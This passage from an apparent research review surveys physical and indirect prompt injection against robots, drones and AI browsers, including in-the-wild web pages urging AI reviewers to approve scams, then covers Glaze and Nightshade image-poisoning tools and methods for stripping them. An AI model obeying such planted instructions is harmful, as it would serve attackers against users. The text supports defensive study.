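Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used misleading signs against models that land drones in an emergency, drive cars and track objects from the air, and against a real robotic vehicle. A program optimised the signs' wording, but people could read every word. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies written notes placed where a robot is working and meant to redirect it without access to its software or network. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) strengthens such messages with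 extra wording and warning symbols, and its authors point out that this requires no imperceptible changes to pixels.

Written instructions avoid most of the problems that weaken computed patterns. Large letters stay legible on camera, and any model that reads English can understand them, so the attacker needs neither the target model's parameters nor a similar open model. Developers cannot simply stop a model from reading text, because a delivery robot, for example, has to obey a genuine "road closed" sign.

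Willison (2025) discusses a report by the security team at the browser maker Brave on text instructions in screenshots that people could not see but AI browsers could follow. Such faint text is imperceptible in the everyday sense, but it differs from an adversarial perturbation because the software reads it correctly and the attacker does not have to optimize it against a neural network.

### What real attackers have used

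By late 2026, researchers had found written instructions aimed at AI systems in real use but had published no comparable finding of computed perturbations. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected web pages containing instructions meant to make AI systems approve scams, send money, delete data or praise a business. Plain visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. On other pages, the instructions were in the source code or the text was transparent.

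One page advertising military glasses at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. One attempt drew its words as an image, apparently so that software that reads text in pictures would pick them up. This is the closest known case to an attack through pixels. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed advertisement checker.

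Google searched a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month for phrases typical of indirect prompt injection. It had its Gemini model sort the results and checked the remainder by hand. Most of the cases it found were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or requests that AI systems stay away. The few attempts to steal data were crude, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own real-world examples in the same week.

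Written instructions often fail too. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari (2026) found that models followed them at most 8% of the time, a rate reached with smaller models that received the page as plain text. Keeping the page's structure made them less likely to comply. But an instruction takes almost no effort to write, and the attacker can repeat it on thousands of pages. Defenders do not expect a permanent fix. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that the problem is not one "you 'solve' and move on".

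These searches reveal little about how often attackers perturb images. Google examined the text of pages and left out most social media, where a perturbed picture would be most useful. In both collections, nearly all the instructions were in a page's text or code, not in a picture. The record therefore confirms that attackers prefer writing instructions to computing perturbations, as Gilmer and colleagues would have expected, but nobody has yet searched for perturbed pictures on a similar scale.

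### Artists who alter their own pictures

Artists use subtle perturbations the most. Companies train image generators on pictures they collect from the web, and anyone can train an existing generator further on one artist's work until it imitates that artist's style. According to Chicago Magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the artist Kim Van Deun came across Fawkes, a program that alters portraits to hinder face recognition. She emailed its creators at the University of Chicago to ask whether it could also protect her art.

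The laboratory, which Ben Zhao helps to lead, released Glaze in 2023. Glaze first has a computer redraw the artwork x in a very different style, which gives a second picture s. It then looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(s)‖², while the visible change stays below a limit p

F is an encoder of the kind image generators use. A charcoal portrait might still look like charcoal to people but resemble an oil painting to the generator, which then learns the wrong style. The limit p applies to a learned measure of visual difference rather than one of the simple norms, so Glaze avoids one of the main criticisms of the standard rules. The makers say its changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. In their own evaluation, which included surveys of more than 1,000 artists, Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions.

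Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is meant to damage the generator. As *GLEAN* (2024) explains, it produces pictures that appear to match their captions but that an encoder represents very differently. For example, a picture captioned "dog" might look like a dog to people but like a cat to the encoder. A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. Nightshade's makers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator. So few can be enough because even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one subject.

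Both programs spread quickly. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that people downloaded Nightshade more than 250,000 times in its first five days, and that Zhao told VentureBeat the response was beyond anything the team had imagined. Glaze had passed 1.3 million downloads, and thousands of artists were using a web version, when Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab* profiled the laboratory. The total is probably higher now. Downloads do not show how many artists use the programs regularly, or how many pictures in a training set carry the protection.

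### Removing the protection

Other researchers soon found ways to remove Glaze's perturbations. One of the simplest is noisy upscaling, in which a program adds random noise to the picture and then uses an image generator to enlarge and clean it. The noise masks the perturbation, and the generator fills in plausible detail. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, a 2024 study co-written by Nicholas Carlini, found that such ready-made methods could defeat Glaze and similar tools. DiffPure, an existing method that also cleans pictures with a generator, showed promising results.

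The Glaze team responded with public statements and version 2.1, which it said was more resistant to attacks that add noise or discard information. *GLEAN* then described a program trained on pictures protected by version 2.1. The program tries to isolate and remove the perturbation directly, without passing the picture through a generator, and the paper also reports promising results.

LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2025, can both detect and remove the protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it works. A network learns to ignore what a picture shows and to reconstruct only the perturbation, δ̂. The program then calculates the entropy of that reconstruction, a measure of how much information it contains:

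H(δ̂) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the reconstruction that has the i-th value. If the network finds almost nothing, the reconstruction is nearly blank and its entropy is low. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program treats the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern:

x_clean = x − δ̂

The detection method worked on several kinds of protection, including patterns like those of Glaze and Nightshade, and on moderately edited pictures. It works because the protective patterns resemble one another, so a tool that produced more varied patterns might be harder to detect. The paper explores such designs.

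Artists who use Glaze are at a lasting disadvantage against imitators. A new version protects only the pictures an artist publishes from then on. Copies already downloaded have the older protection, and an imitator can keep them until somebody releases a better program for removing it. Glaze's makers acknowledge that it is not a permanent solution and that a future method could overcome it.

### Whether temporary protection counts

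Whether a protective perturbation works depends on whom the artist wants to stop. A casual imitator who trains a generator on 20 downloaded pictures may not know that they are perturbed, and the protection will work until that person learns to remove it. A determined imitator needs to succeed only once, because they can then share the trained model with others.

Nightshade's makers say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until it makes sense for companies to pay for licences, a more modest aim than permanent protection. Programs like LightShed weaken this strategy by removing the perturbations automatically. But a company that detects a protected picture can also leave it out of training instead of cleaning it, which is what the artist wanted. Even a perturbation that fools no network could then work as a request to exclude the picture, which the company has a reason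 to respect.

No one has publicly measured how often companies do either, or shown that Nightshade has made a commercial generator worse. The best evidence for these tools is therefore that so many people want them. Artists have a real motive, and they use the perturbations on their own published work. Alternatives such as a large watermark or keeping the work offline reduce their audience, so a faint change has a clear advantage over a crude one, which is rare among the cases examined so far.

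Protection that lasts a year or two matters to an artist if it keeps image generators from imitating their style while they are trying to sell their work, but it does much less for artists as a group. According to Longreads' summary of the laboratory's story, protecting artists one at a time would not solve the larger problem of companies collecting pictures without consent.
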